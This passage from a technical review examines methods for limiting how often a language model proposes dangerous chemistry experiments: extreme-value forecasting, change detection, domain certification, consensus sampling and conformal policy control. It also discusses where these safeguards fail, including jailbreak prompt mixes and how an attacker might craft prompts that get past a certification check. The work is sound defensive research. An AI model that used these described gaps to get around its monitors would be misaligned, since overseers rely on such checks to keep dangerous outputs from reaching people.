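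Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. It holds for many distributions but not all.

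They tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Each test used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

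Such a forecast could warn a laboratory before anything dangerous has appeared in the test, but it is not an upper bound. It assumes that the test and the campaign draw prompts from the same distribution, and that the trend continues beyond the data. A hazard that arises only with one unusual reagent might not affect the ten riskiest test prompts at all, so the forecast could miss it. Jones and colleagues studied people asking for dangerous substances, and nobody has shown that accidental hazards follow the same pattern.

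#### Later methods

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight those answers by how likely the original model was to write them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

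In the same study, another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. The probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, but 19% for one rewording of it. A laboratory that measured a tiny probability on one prompt would therefore know very little about the probability on the next. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a program that reliably recognizes harm. For chemistry, someone would have to build a version of the model that makes more dangerous mistakes of the same kinds as the original. A version that merely agrees to harmful requests might not make those mistakes.

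Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, look for the inputs where failures concentrate. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one template, 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their software starts with random values, then gives more runs to the values that produced failures, and corrects the final estimate for this uneven sampling. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing.

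A chemistry prompt has similar slots for the reaction, solvents, scale and past yields, and the method works with a rented model. But it needs data that includes some failures before it can be used to predict where they occur. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and template that produced too few failures.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) by using a score that also ranks the harmless answers. Their software keeps the prompts that gave the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts with answers at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used it to find excessively long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 runs. A laboratory could use predicted heat release as the score, but this would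 miss any hazard that the prediction ignores. The prompts in their tests were artificial strings of tokens, and they state that the probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

### Detecting a changed model

The rate of dangerous proposals measured in testing applies only to the model version, prompt template and mix of tasks tested. A model's behaviour can change from month to month while its name stays the same, so a laboratory needs a way to notice changes.

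The usual way to detect a change in the model is a two-sample test. The laboratory stores answers to a fixed set of prompts during safety testing, collects new answers to the same prompts later, and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. In a permutation test, software measures the difference between the groups, then mixes all the answers together and splits them at random many times, measuring the difference after each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ at least as much as the real groups do, the model has probably changed.

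The methods differ mainly in what they compare. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares whole answers, and *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of the writing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests only one token but records the probabilities of the top candidates, where the provider reveals them. This is inexpensive and can detect a change too small to alter the chosen word.

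The number of proposals a laboratory needs to sample depends on how common the changed behaviour is. The table shows the number needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The middle row is Kaur's figure, and the other rows use the same formula.

| What rises | From | To | Proposals from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of DMSO | 20% | 30% | About 230 |
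| Dangerous proposals | 0.5% | 1% | About 3,700 |
| Dangerous proposals | 0.05% | 0.1% | About 37,000 |

A few hundred samples can therefore reveal that a model has begun to favour different solvents, but not that its rate of dangerous proposals has doubled from a low level. If an update made one proposal in 1,000 dangerous and left the rest unchanged, most of these tests would miss the change.

These tests can also miss broader changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models, a test of whole answers detected a switch to a compressed version less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. Tests can also mistake the same model for a different one when two services run it with different software. A laboratory should take its baseline from the service it will use, and repeat the comparison a few times before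 any update to see how much the answers normally vary.

### Reviewing changes before they take effect

Detection comes after the change, possibly after the robot has run several batches. The chemical industry reviews planned changes in advance. In the United States, the process safety rule 29 CFR 1910.119 requires employers at plants that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for "management of change". Before changing a chemical, equipment or an operating procedure, the employer must consider the technical reason, the effect on safety and health, any new instructions for operators, how long the change will last, and who must authorize it. The employer must also train the affected workers before restarting the process.

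Most laboratories that run reactions in tiny wells hold too little material for the rule to apply, but they could still adopt the procedure. Before the next batch, a named person would have to approve any new model version, edited system prompt, change to the attached documents or added reagent, and decide which tests to repeat.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for one that meets the same specification. A model update is different, even if the name stays the same and the new version scores higher on general benchmarks, because a model writing free text has no checkable specification of which mixtures it will propose. The cautious choice is to treat every update as a change and count earlier clean tests only as prior evidence about the new version.

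Past results are harder to handle because they change the prompt after every batch, too often for a formal review each time. The original test therefore has to include prompts with past results like those the campaign will produce. If the results move outside that range, for example because the best yields now come from a family of reagents that no test prompt contained, the laboratory should pause and test again.

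A provider may also change a rented model without notice. The laboratory can request a fixed version where one is available and run a small comparison test before each batch. If the test indicates a change, the software can hold the batch until someone has reviewed it.

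## Can a limit be proved that holds for every prompt?

A test applies only to the mix of prompts it sampled, and a campaign produces a new prompt after every batch. A proof could cover prompts that nobody has tried, but most proofs about language models don't. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the chance of a harmful answer to one given prompt. Its main advance is in lower bounds, which can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues extended their search from single prompts to a mix of jailbreak prompts. On their test for insecure code, they certified with 95% confidence that at least 27% of the mix was risky for every model they tried.

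*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that holds for every possible prompt, including one written by an attacker. The method, domain certification, is designed for chatbots that should stay on one subject. One of the paper's examples of what can go wrong is a supermarket's meal planner, which in 2023 suggested a recipe that would create chlorine gas.

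A second model assigns a probability to every possible text, and a proof shows that the main model won't produce any text much more often than the second model would. For a laboratory, this is the closest option to a verified set that still lets the model write free text, and nobody has to list the permitted proposals.

### A guide that never reads the prompt

The second model, called the guide, is small, and its developers train it only on acceptable text. Emde and colleagues' algorithm, VALID, uses it to check each answer from the main model:

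1. The main model reads the prompt x and samples an answer y, which is N tokens long. The software multiplies the token probabilities to get L(y | x), the chance that the main model would write y after x.
2. The guide calculates G(y), the chance that it would write the same text with no prompt at all.
3. The software accepts y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a threshold that the user sets.
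4. Otherwise it discards y and returns to step 1. After T rejections it gives no answer.

The allowance grows with N because the per-token differences between the models multiply over the length of an answer. Suppose the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The ratio between the models is then 2 per token for the on-topic answer and 10 per token for the off-topic one. A threshold between k = 1 and k = 3.3 separates the two at any length, whereas a fixed allowance would block even on-topic answers once they were long enough.

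The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which limits how far a model can depart from a "safe" model trained without a given copyrighted work. The safe model still conditions on the prompt, so it will reproduce the work if the prompt contains the text and a request to repeat it. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a word processor doesn't infringe copyright when somebody pastes a poem into it. But a laboratory could not accept an explosion on the grounds that the prompt described the experiment that caused it. Emde and colleagues' guide gives y the same probability whatever the prompt contains.

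### Why the limit holds

Let M(y | x) be the chance that the whole system, with the check included, returns y. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

If L(y | x) is above the limit in step 3, the software never accepts y. Otherwise, the main model draws y on each try with a probability no higher than the limit. In both cases, the chance that a single try produces y and the software accepts it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance over T tries is at most T times that.

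Suppose a dangerous recipe has 20 tokens, the guide gives it a probability of 2^(−60), and the laboratory sets k = 1 and T = 5. The limit in step 3 is 2^20 × 2^(−60) = 2^(−40), or about 9 × 10^(−13). With five tries, the system returns this recipe with probability at most 4.5 × 10^(−12). If a prompt made the main model 10% likely to write the recipe, the software would reject it every time. An attacker who wants a particular dangerous text therefore has to find a prompt that makes the main model unlikely to write it.

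The main model doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound still holds if a laboratory replaces the model or a provider updates it without notice. The check may reject more of the new version's good answers, and the laboratory would then lose some useful experiments. L(y | x) must be the probability under the settings that the software uses. For example, a service that samples at temperature 0.2 but reports the probabilities for temperature 1 would make the check too lenient for the most likely answers.

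If the guide assigned zero probability to everything outside a verified set, the bound there would also be zero, and the guarantee would be the same as the set-based one. A trained guide assigns dangerous text a small probability, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how small that probability is.

### From one recipe to all of them

A bound of 4.5 × 10^(−12) covers a single string. If a billion dangerous strings each had this bound, the system could return one of them with a probability of up to 0.45% per proposal. Over 1,000 proposals, the chance of returning at least one dangerous string could reach 99%.

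Emde and colleagues take a finite set of unwanted answers and certify that even the most likely one has a probability of at most ε. They don't add up the probabilities of all forbidden texts, because the number of such texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set exactly. The limit is easy to misread as covering the whole test set, when it applies to each answer separately. They suggest that a service with ten requests a second, whose owner can tolerate one unwanted answer from the test set per year, should aim for an ε of about 10^(−9). At that limit, any particular answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year, but a test set of 1,000 answers, each at the limit, could produce about 315 appearances a year.

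Short structured proposals make the sum possible. Vyas and colleagues show that a limit of this kind carries over from single outputs to any set of them. For a set F of dangerous proposals that are all N tokens long, VALID's version is

M(F | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F),

where G(F) is the guide's total probability for the set. In the toy example, reviewers forbade 14 conditions. If each record has one token for the base, one for the solvent and one for the temperature, the guide needs only 14 calculations to find G(F). Suppose the total is one in a million, with k = 2 and T = 1. The factor is 2^6 = 64, so the chance of a forbidden proposal is at most 0.0064% per experiment and 6.4% over 1,000 experiments. The campaign figure requires no assumption that the proposals are independent, because the bound holds for whatever prompt the past results produce.

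But a laboratory that can list the 14 conditions doesn't need to calculate the sum, because it can block them and reduce the chance to zero. Domain certification would be more useful against hazards that nobody has listed, and for those a laboratory could estimate G(F) by sampling from the guide. Because the guide takes no prompt, there is only one distribution to test. With the factor of 64, setting a 1% limit on the risk over 1,000 experiments would take about 19 million guide samples with nothing dangerous among them, and a person or program would have to judge every sample. That is 64 times as many as the roughly 300,000 needed to test the main model directly, but the result would hold for every prompt.

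Larger search spaces need larger factors. A guide that spread its probability evenly over the 180,000 Mitsunobu conditions would give each a probability of about 1 in 180,000. The software would have to allow a factor of 18,000 to accept a condition that the main model chooses with 10% probability.

If the main model runs at temperature zero and the threshold k is low enough, a program can also list every text that could pass, and reviewers could verify that list as a search space. At temperature zero, the main model gives its chosen answer y a probability of 1, so the software accepts y only if G(y) ≥ 2^(−kN). The guide's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(kN) texts of length N can pass. For k = 1 and N = 20 that is about a million, and a program could find them all by searching the guide's likely continuations. At the thresholds that worked best in practice, the list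 would be far too long to review.

### What the experiments found

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects, training each guide from scratch:

| Acceptable text | Main model | Size of the guide (parameters) | Unwanted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million | Film reviews, other general text and the Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | News on other subjects, plus the texts above |
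| Answers to medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

With k set so that the software rejected 10% of acceptable texts, 95% of the unwanted texts in all three tests had a bound below 10^(−10). But any particular long text is improbable, even from a model with no check, so a better measure is how far the bound falls below the main model's own probability of writing the text after an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the bound was at least two million times lower than that probability for 99% of the unwanted answers, and about 10^24 times lower for the median answer.

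In the medical test, the threshold k = 5.35 best separated acceptable from unwanted answers, rejecting 99% of unwanted answers and only 1% of acceptable ones. But it lets the main model's probability for a text exceed the guide's by a factor of about 41 per token, compared with 2 in the worked example. For the 20-token recipe in that example, the bound would be far above 1, so it would not limit the probability at all. The bound at this threshold is useful only for texts where the guide typically gives each token a probability below 1/41.

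The drop in accuracy depended heavily on how much the acceptable answers resembled the guide's training data, which came from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. Emde and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the software would also accept that answer written out.

| Limit on each unwanted test answer (ε) | Score on PubMedQA | Score on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam |
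|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.4% | Not reported |
| 1 | Not reported | 37.1% |
| 10^(−5) | 66.7% | Not reported |
| 10^(−10) | 47.7% | 14.1% |

The threshold that gave a limit of 1 left a score of only 37.1% on the MMLU questions, even though a limit of 1 restricts nothing, since no probability can exceed it. With a looser threshold, the score was 65%. The exam questions were medical, but their style differed enough from the guide's training text that it treated many correct answers as out of domain. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on similar questions would help a lot. A chemistry guide would have the same problem whenever a campaign moved to a new kind of reaction, and it would probably reject the most original proposals first.

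Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the share of acceptable answers that were rejected at most thresholds, and made the bound only five times weaker. Training the medical guide took only about two hours on eight high-end chips. A guide with 60 million parameters did about as well as the one with 184 million by some measures, but one with 27 million was clearly worse.

### Why chemistry would be harder

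None of these tests involved chemistry, and there seems to be no published test of domain certification on proposed experiments. The medical guide had to distinguish medicine from subjects such as geography. A chemistry guide would have to distinguish sodium hydride in THF, a routine mixture, from sodium hydride in DMSO, even though the two recipes might differ by a single word.

Foreign texts can be much harder to detect when they resemble the permitted ones. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested a related method, a detector that compares the probabilities a text receives from an ordinary model and from a copy trained further on the permitted subject. On texts from distant sources, it could catch 95% of the foreign texts while wrongly flagging at most 1.7% of the permitted ones. When one section of a news collection was permitted and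 the others were foreign, catching 95% of the foreign articles meant flagging 67% to 80% of the permitted ones. The detector did much better on some other close comparisons, so similar style doesn't always prevent it from working. But it compares two large models, and a small guide trained from scratch would probably be worse at such distinctions. Emde and colleagues say their guide may be unable to tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings.

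The training data matters even more. Sodium hydride in DMSO is so common in the literature that a guide trained on published procedures would give the mixture a substantial probability. The theorem would still be true, but the bound for that mixture would be high. Somebody would first have to remove the dangerous recipes from the training data, which would take much the same knowledge as a hazard review. Even then, the guide might combine the sodium hydride from one safe recipe with the DMSO from another.

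The guide doesn't read the prompt, so it also can't detect when a harmless answer is wrong for the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot's guide would accept "Once a year" in reply to a question about how often to shower. "Add 5 mL and heat to 60 °C" is harmless or dangerous depending on what is already in the flask, so the main model would have to repeat every ingredient, amount and condition in each proposal. More complete records are easier for the guide to assess, but very short ones, like the three-token records in the toy example, get high probabilities from almost any guide. Short answers can also belong to more than one subject, so Emde and colleagues concentrated on medical answers of at least ten tokens.

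Finally, the software needs the main model's probability for the whole answer, which a laboratory that rents a model may be unable to get. If the model reasons before answering, that probability is a sum over all the reasoning that might lead to the answer, which nobody can compute. The software can instead treat the reasoning as part of the prompt, because the theorem covers any prompt. But by the end of its reasoning, a model often gives one answer a probability close to 1, so the software would reject more good proposals.

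### Limits set by models that read the prompt

Some newer methods compare the main model with other models that are also given the prompt. This makes it easier to accept useful answers, but the limit then varies with the prompt.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), another copyright method, limits how far the main model's probabilities may depart from a safe model's at each token, instead of discarding finished answers. The paper proves that these per-token limits add up to a limit for the whole text. The limit is on the average departure, whereas VALID limits the worst case. Vyas and colleagues consider both kinds of limit, and the choice matters a great deal for rare dangers. If a safe model gives all dangerous proposals together a probability of 2^(−60), a worst-case limit of one bit lets the main model double that to 2^(−59). An average limit of one bit lets the probability rise to about 1.9%,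 because a huge increase on a few proposals barely changes the average.

A worst-case limit can still allow the harm it was meant to prevent. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' condition and still enable word-for-word copying.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several main models and no guide. The user states how many of the models, s, are probably safe, but doesn't need to know which ones. In each round, the software picks a model at random, draws a proposal from it and finds the probability that each model gives to that proposal. It accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. For any prompt and any set of dangerous outputs, the chance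 of a dangerous answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to list or add up the dangerous outputs.

Suppose three models propose sodium hydride in DMSO with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 30%. Picking a model at random would produce the mixture about 10% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 5 would produce it at most 0.5% of the time, but the software often gives no answer when the safe models rarely agree. If the two safe models' probabilities overlap by 20%, it could give no answer up to 59% of the time with R = 5. Raising R to 20 lowers that maximum to 12% but raises the limit on the mixture to 2%. Kalai and colleagues note that long free text may overlap very little, while tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas may overlap substantially, which is encouraging for structured proposals. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*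 (2025) argues that the method is not yet robust or practical enough to deploy, and proposes a version that gives less weight to models that seem unsafe for a task.

The harder problem for a laboratory is that its models may share a mistake. If all three learned from the literature to propose sodium hydride in DMSO 10% of the time, their agreement would make consensus sampling more likely to accept the mixture.

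## Can risk be kept below a chosen level while the model learns from results?

Each experiment in a campaign gives evidence about safety as well as yield, such as whether the mixture boiled over. Conformal methods use these records to limit the average rate of bad outcomes to a level α that the user chooses, without assuming anything about how the model works inside. The simplest of these methods assume that future proposals will resemble past ones, which stops being true once the model learns from results. Newer methods correct for this change, and one also calculates how far a model may depart from a trusted way of choosing experiments.

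### Setting a threshold from past proposals

Suppose a program gives every proposal a hazard score, and the laboratory runs only those that score below a threshold. The laboratory's calibration data are n past proposals from the same source as the next one, and it knows which of them are dangerous. The loss for a proposal is 1 if it is dangerous and scores below the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

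(total loss on the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration proposals and α = 1%, the left side is (k + 1)/1,000, where k is the number of dangerous calibration proposals that get through. The laboratory can therefore loosen the threshold as long as no more than nine get through. The chance that the next proposal is dangerous and gets through is then at most 1%. This bound holds even if the hazard scores are poor, although the laboratory will have to reject more safe proposals.

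The proof starts with a threshold chosen as if the next proposal's loss were already known, so that the average loss over all n + 1 proposals is at most α. If the proposals are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α. Because its loss is actually unknown, the formula assumes the worst value, 1. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets additional dangerous proposals through.

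The same rule works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. In one test, software outlined growths in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of each growth that it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the loss probably exceeded 10% in many splits. Some of that spread comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images, but the guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

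The "+ 1" in the formula sets a floor. Even if the threshold lets nothing dangerous through, the left side is still 1/(n + 1), so the method can't certify any α below that. A limit of one in a million needs 999,999 labelled proposals. With fewer, the rule falls back on its strictest setting, which in this example means running nothing. (The bound of 3/n from a clean test is higher because it holds with 95% confidence, not just on average.)

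### Why a closed loop breaks the guarantee

Unlike independent draws from an unchanging source, a campaign's proposals are not exchangeable, because each one depends on earlier results. In the Liverpool restarts, the recipe family that later did best was rare until the model received results, so a threshold set using the early proposals would have been based on almost no examples of that family.

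*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "feedback covariate shift" for this situation, in which the data collected so far determine which experiments the program is likely to choose next but don't affect what happens in any given experiment. For example, a recipe has the same chance of overheating whether the robot runs it in the first week or the tenth.

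Since only the choice of recipes changes, a laboratory can correct for it by reweighting the old data, as in importance sampling. Each old proposal x gets the weight

new probability of proposing x / old probability of proposing x,

which is called a likelihood ratio. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration proposals used sodium hydride and two of those were dangerous, while the other 990 proposals were all safe. The plain rate is 0.2%. If the results then lead the model to use sodium hydride in 60% of its proposals instead of 1%, each old hydride proposal should count 60 times and each of the others about 0.4 times. The estimated rate becomes 2 × 60 / 1,000 = 12%. This estimate appears to rest on 1,000 proposals, but it depends almost entirely on ten.

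Fannjiang and colleagues studied programs that design proteins. The person running such a program chooses how it draws its designs, and so usually knows both probabilities. One set of ratios isn't enough, because the old data also determine the new distribution. Their method therefore recalculates that distribution for each data point, as if that point were the new design and the new design were in the data. They prove that, for one round of design, the resulting prediction intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, whatever model makes the predictions.

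In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the proof to every round of a campaign by weighting each possible order of the data by its probability. This is generally infeasible to compute, since even 20 data points have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. If the outcome of each recipe doesn't depend on when the robot runs it, much of the calculation cancels. A campaign with 32 starting points and five further rounds still needs about 52 million terms, so they include only the last few rounds in the calculation. Including only the last two reduces this to 1,332 terms.

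In 1,000 repeats of a five-round protein design simulation, the shortened version's intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed, while those of two older methods fell short. When a neural network made the predictions, the intervals still met the guaranteed rate over ten rounds but were occasionally infinitely wide, and therefore uninformative. This happened because the program had moved too far from its data for any valid interval to be narrow, and limiting how far it moved fixed the problem.

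The 2024 guarantee applies to a given way of choosing experiments. It no longer holds if a laboratory looks for the right limit by estimating the risk of many versions of its model and using the least restricted one that looks safe, because this selection favours versions whose risk was underestimated.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make that choice part of the calibration. A policy is a proposer described by its probabilities π(x | h), where h now includes the prompt as well as past results. Their method needs a reference policy π₀ whose average loss the laboratory trusts to be at most α, and a new policy π₁ that may perform better but might not be safe. It works as follows:

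1. The laboratory runs the reference policy and records the loss of each proposal.
2. It uses some of these results to improve the policy and keeps the rest as calibration data.
3. Software finds a cap β, which limits how much more often than the reference policy the new one may make any proposal.
4. The new policy makes proposals, and the software discards some of them at random so that the remaining ones respect the cap.

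The capped policy is

π_β(x | h) = min(π₁(x | h), β × π₀(x | h)) / ψ(β).

The normalizing constant ψ(β) is the sum of the numerator over all possible proposals. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows an invented example with a cap of 20.

| Proposal | Reference policy | New policy | Numerator | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine conditions | 95% | 10% | 10% | 24.9% |
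| Promising conditions | 4.99% | 30% | 30% | 74.6% |
| Sodium hydride in DMF (a missed hazard) | 0.01% | 40% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Sodium hydride in DMSO (banned) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 40.2% | 100% |

The capped policy favours the promising conditions even more strongly than the new policy does, while proposing the missed hazard 80 times less often.

Nobody could add up the numerator over every text a language model might write, but step 4 doesn't require it. The software draws a proposal from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × π₀/π₁, or always if that ratio is above 1. This is rejection sampling. In the example, it always accepts the first two kinds of proposal, accepts sodium hydride in DMF once in 200 times and never accepts it in DMSO. It accepts 40.2% of proposals overall, which is ψ(β), so it needs about 2.5 attempts on average. When the cap is very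 low, drawing from the reference policy and discarding some of its proposals takes fewer attempts. (VALID also compares two models' probabilities, but its guide never reads the prompt, while the reference policy may.)

#### Choosing the cap

To choose β, the software tries caps from the smallest upwards. For each one, it gives calibration proposal i the weight wᵢ = π_β/π₀ and calculates

(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max),

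where w_max is the largest weight the next proposal could have. This is an estimate of the capped policy's average loss that assumes the worst about the next proposal. The software stops at the first cap for which it exceeds α and uses the one before. If every weight is 1, the expression becomes the earlier formula, (total loss + 1)/(n + 1). Once later policies have added to the data, the weights compare π_β with a mixture of all the policies used so far.

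The earlier proof relied on the fact that a stricter threshold never raises the loss. A cap changes which experiments the policy proposes, not how dangerous each one is, so a higher cap can raise or lower the average loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when a stricter setting can raise the loss, their original rule can fail by almost any amount. Several 2026 papers address the problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* requires the chosen setting to stay stable when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* covers a finite list of settings and proves that the excess risk grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

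Prinster and colleagues also rely on stability. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in proportion, when one calibration proposal replaces another. If such a swap changes the cap by 1% on average, ε is 0.01. With α = 20%, the limit then rises only to 20.8%. With α = one in a million, it rises to about 1%, ten thousand times the target. For very small α, the proof is therefore useful only if the cap hardly depends on any single calibration proposal.

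The theorem also assumes exact weights, which again involve every possible order of the data. The software approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture, and it estimates w_max from a sample. The proof therefore does not quite cover the software, as with SafeOpt.

### What the experiments found

The first of three main experiments tested only the new calibration rule, without a cap on any policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, had answered about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. The method deletes claims when the model's confidence in them is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if the model is 90% sure of a false claim and 80% sure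 of a true one, a threshold of 85% leaves only the false one.

Prinster and colleagues tested 20 targets for the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%. The average share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. One alternative, Learn Then Test, deleted more true claims because it gives a stronger guarantee, that the limit holds with high probability for the particular calibration set in use.

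The second experiment was on active learning, in which a program chooses the measurements that should improve its predictions most. It used three existing datasets, on robot arm movements, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending, each with 1,503 to 33,005 records. The researchers labelled some records infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of features, which a program looking for uncertain cases also tends to choose. Each run began with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and the program then chose ten more.

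With α = 20%, the capped policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target on all three datasets. Its predictions still improved, and in some cases became more accurate than the uncapped policy's. With only ten calibration records, the floor of 1/(n + 1) is about 9%, so no run could have started with a target below that.

The third experiment, a simulation of biomolecular design, is the closest to a language model choosing chemistry experiments. The task was to write a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contained four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, much as some proteins can't be produced in a laboratory. The reference policy was a 14-million-parameter language model trained on the history of an earlier search that had scored about 100,000 sequences. During 20 further rounds, the team trained new versions to favour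 higher-scoring sequences.

Without a cap on the share of infeasible sequences, more than 80% were soon infeasible. With a cap, the infeasible share followed the chosen α while the scores kept improving. Values of α above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. The team deliberately picked a training method known to produce many infeasible sequences, so this was a hard test of the cap.

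A smaller experiment compared ordinary Bayesian optimization, which had to learn an unknown constraint, with a capped version. With the target set at α = 40%, the capped version stayed well below it at three settings of the optimizer's randomness, while the ordinary version went well above it. The capped version's solutions were about as good or better.

These results are encouraging for a method that needs so little knowledge of the problem. But all the tests were simulations or used existing data, and in the design tasks a violation meant a wasted or noisier measurement.

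### Ratio caps and verified sets

A cap also limits danger in a way that needs no calibration data. Let F be the set of all dangerous proposals. The numerator of the capped policy is never more than β × π₀, so adding it up over F and dividing by the normalizing constant gives

π_β(F | h) ≤ β × π₀(F | h) / ψ(β).

Suppose the reference policy proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 times and the cap is 20. If the software makes one attempt and leaves the slot empty after a rejection, the risk is at most 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. If it keeps trying until it accepts a proposal, the limit is 0.002/ψ(β). In the table's example, this limit is 0.002/0.402, or about 0.005, so a cap of 20 allows the missed hazard to become up to about 50 times as common.

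The difference can be much larger. Suppose the reference policy picks at random from the toy example's 106 approved conditions, and the new policy almost always picks the same one. With a cap of 20, the software accepts that condition on about 19% of attempts. If it keeps trying until it accepts a proposal, the laboratory still runs that condition almost every time, so the cap has almost no effect. The calibration step allows for this because the weights include ψ(β). Anyone who sets a cap by hand should limit β/ψ(β) instead of β.

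If the reference policy gives a proposal zero probability, so does the capped policy, whatever the values of β and ψ(β). So if the reference policy can propose only members of a verified set S, the same is true of the capped policy. This satisfies the containment premise, so the set-based guarantee again holds in full if the hazard review was right. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data, a stable cap or trust in the new policy.

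A random choice from the 106 conditions and a language model whose software masks everything outside S are both such reference policies. A language model that writes free text does not qualify, however carefully it is trained, because it gives every text some probability. The theorem about average loss also requires that all policies in use can make the same proposals. A laboratory that wants both guarantees should therefore restrict the new model to the same set of proposals as the reference policy.

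A simple gate would also keep the model inside S, with much less effort. The cap adds a little protection against mistakes in the hazard review. If the review missed a hazard among the 106 conditions, an uncapped model might choose that condition every time, but keeping β/ψ(β) at or below 5 would limit it to at most 5/106, or 4.7%, of the time. Over 50 experiments, the chance of running it at least once could still be 91%, so the cap would mostly delay an accident rather than prevent it.

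### Fitting the method to chemistry

The limit applies to the loss averaged over all the prompts and calibration sets that a laboratory might have had. An α of 1% would therefore allow every proposal for one reaction in a hundred to be dangerous, as long as none of the proposals for the other 99 were. Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy than to judging a particular action, which would matter more to a chemist standing next to the robot.

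The prompts also have to keep coming from the same distribution, and each recipe has to keep behaving the same way. A campaign on a new reaction changes the distribution of prompts. A recipe's behaviour can change even if nobody edits the recipe, for example if a bottle of THF slowly forms explosive peroxides. The researchers recommend recalibrating when conditions shift, which requires new labelled data.

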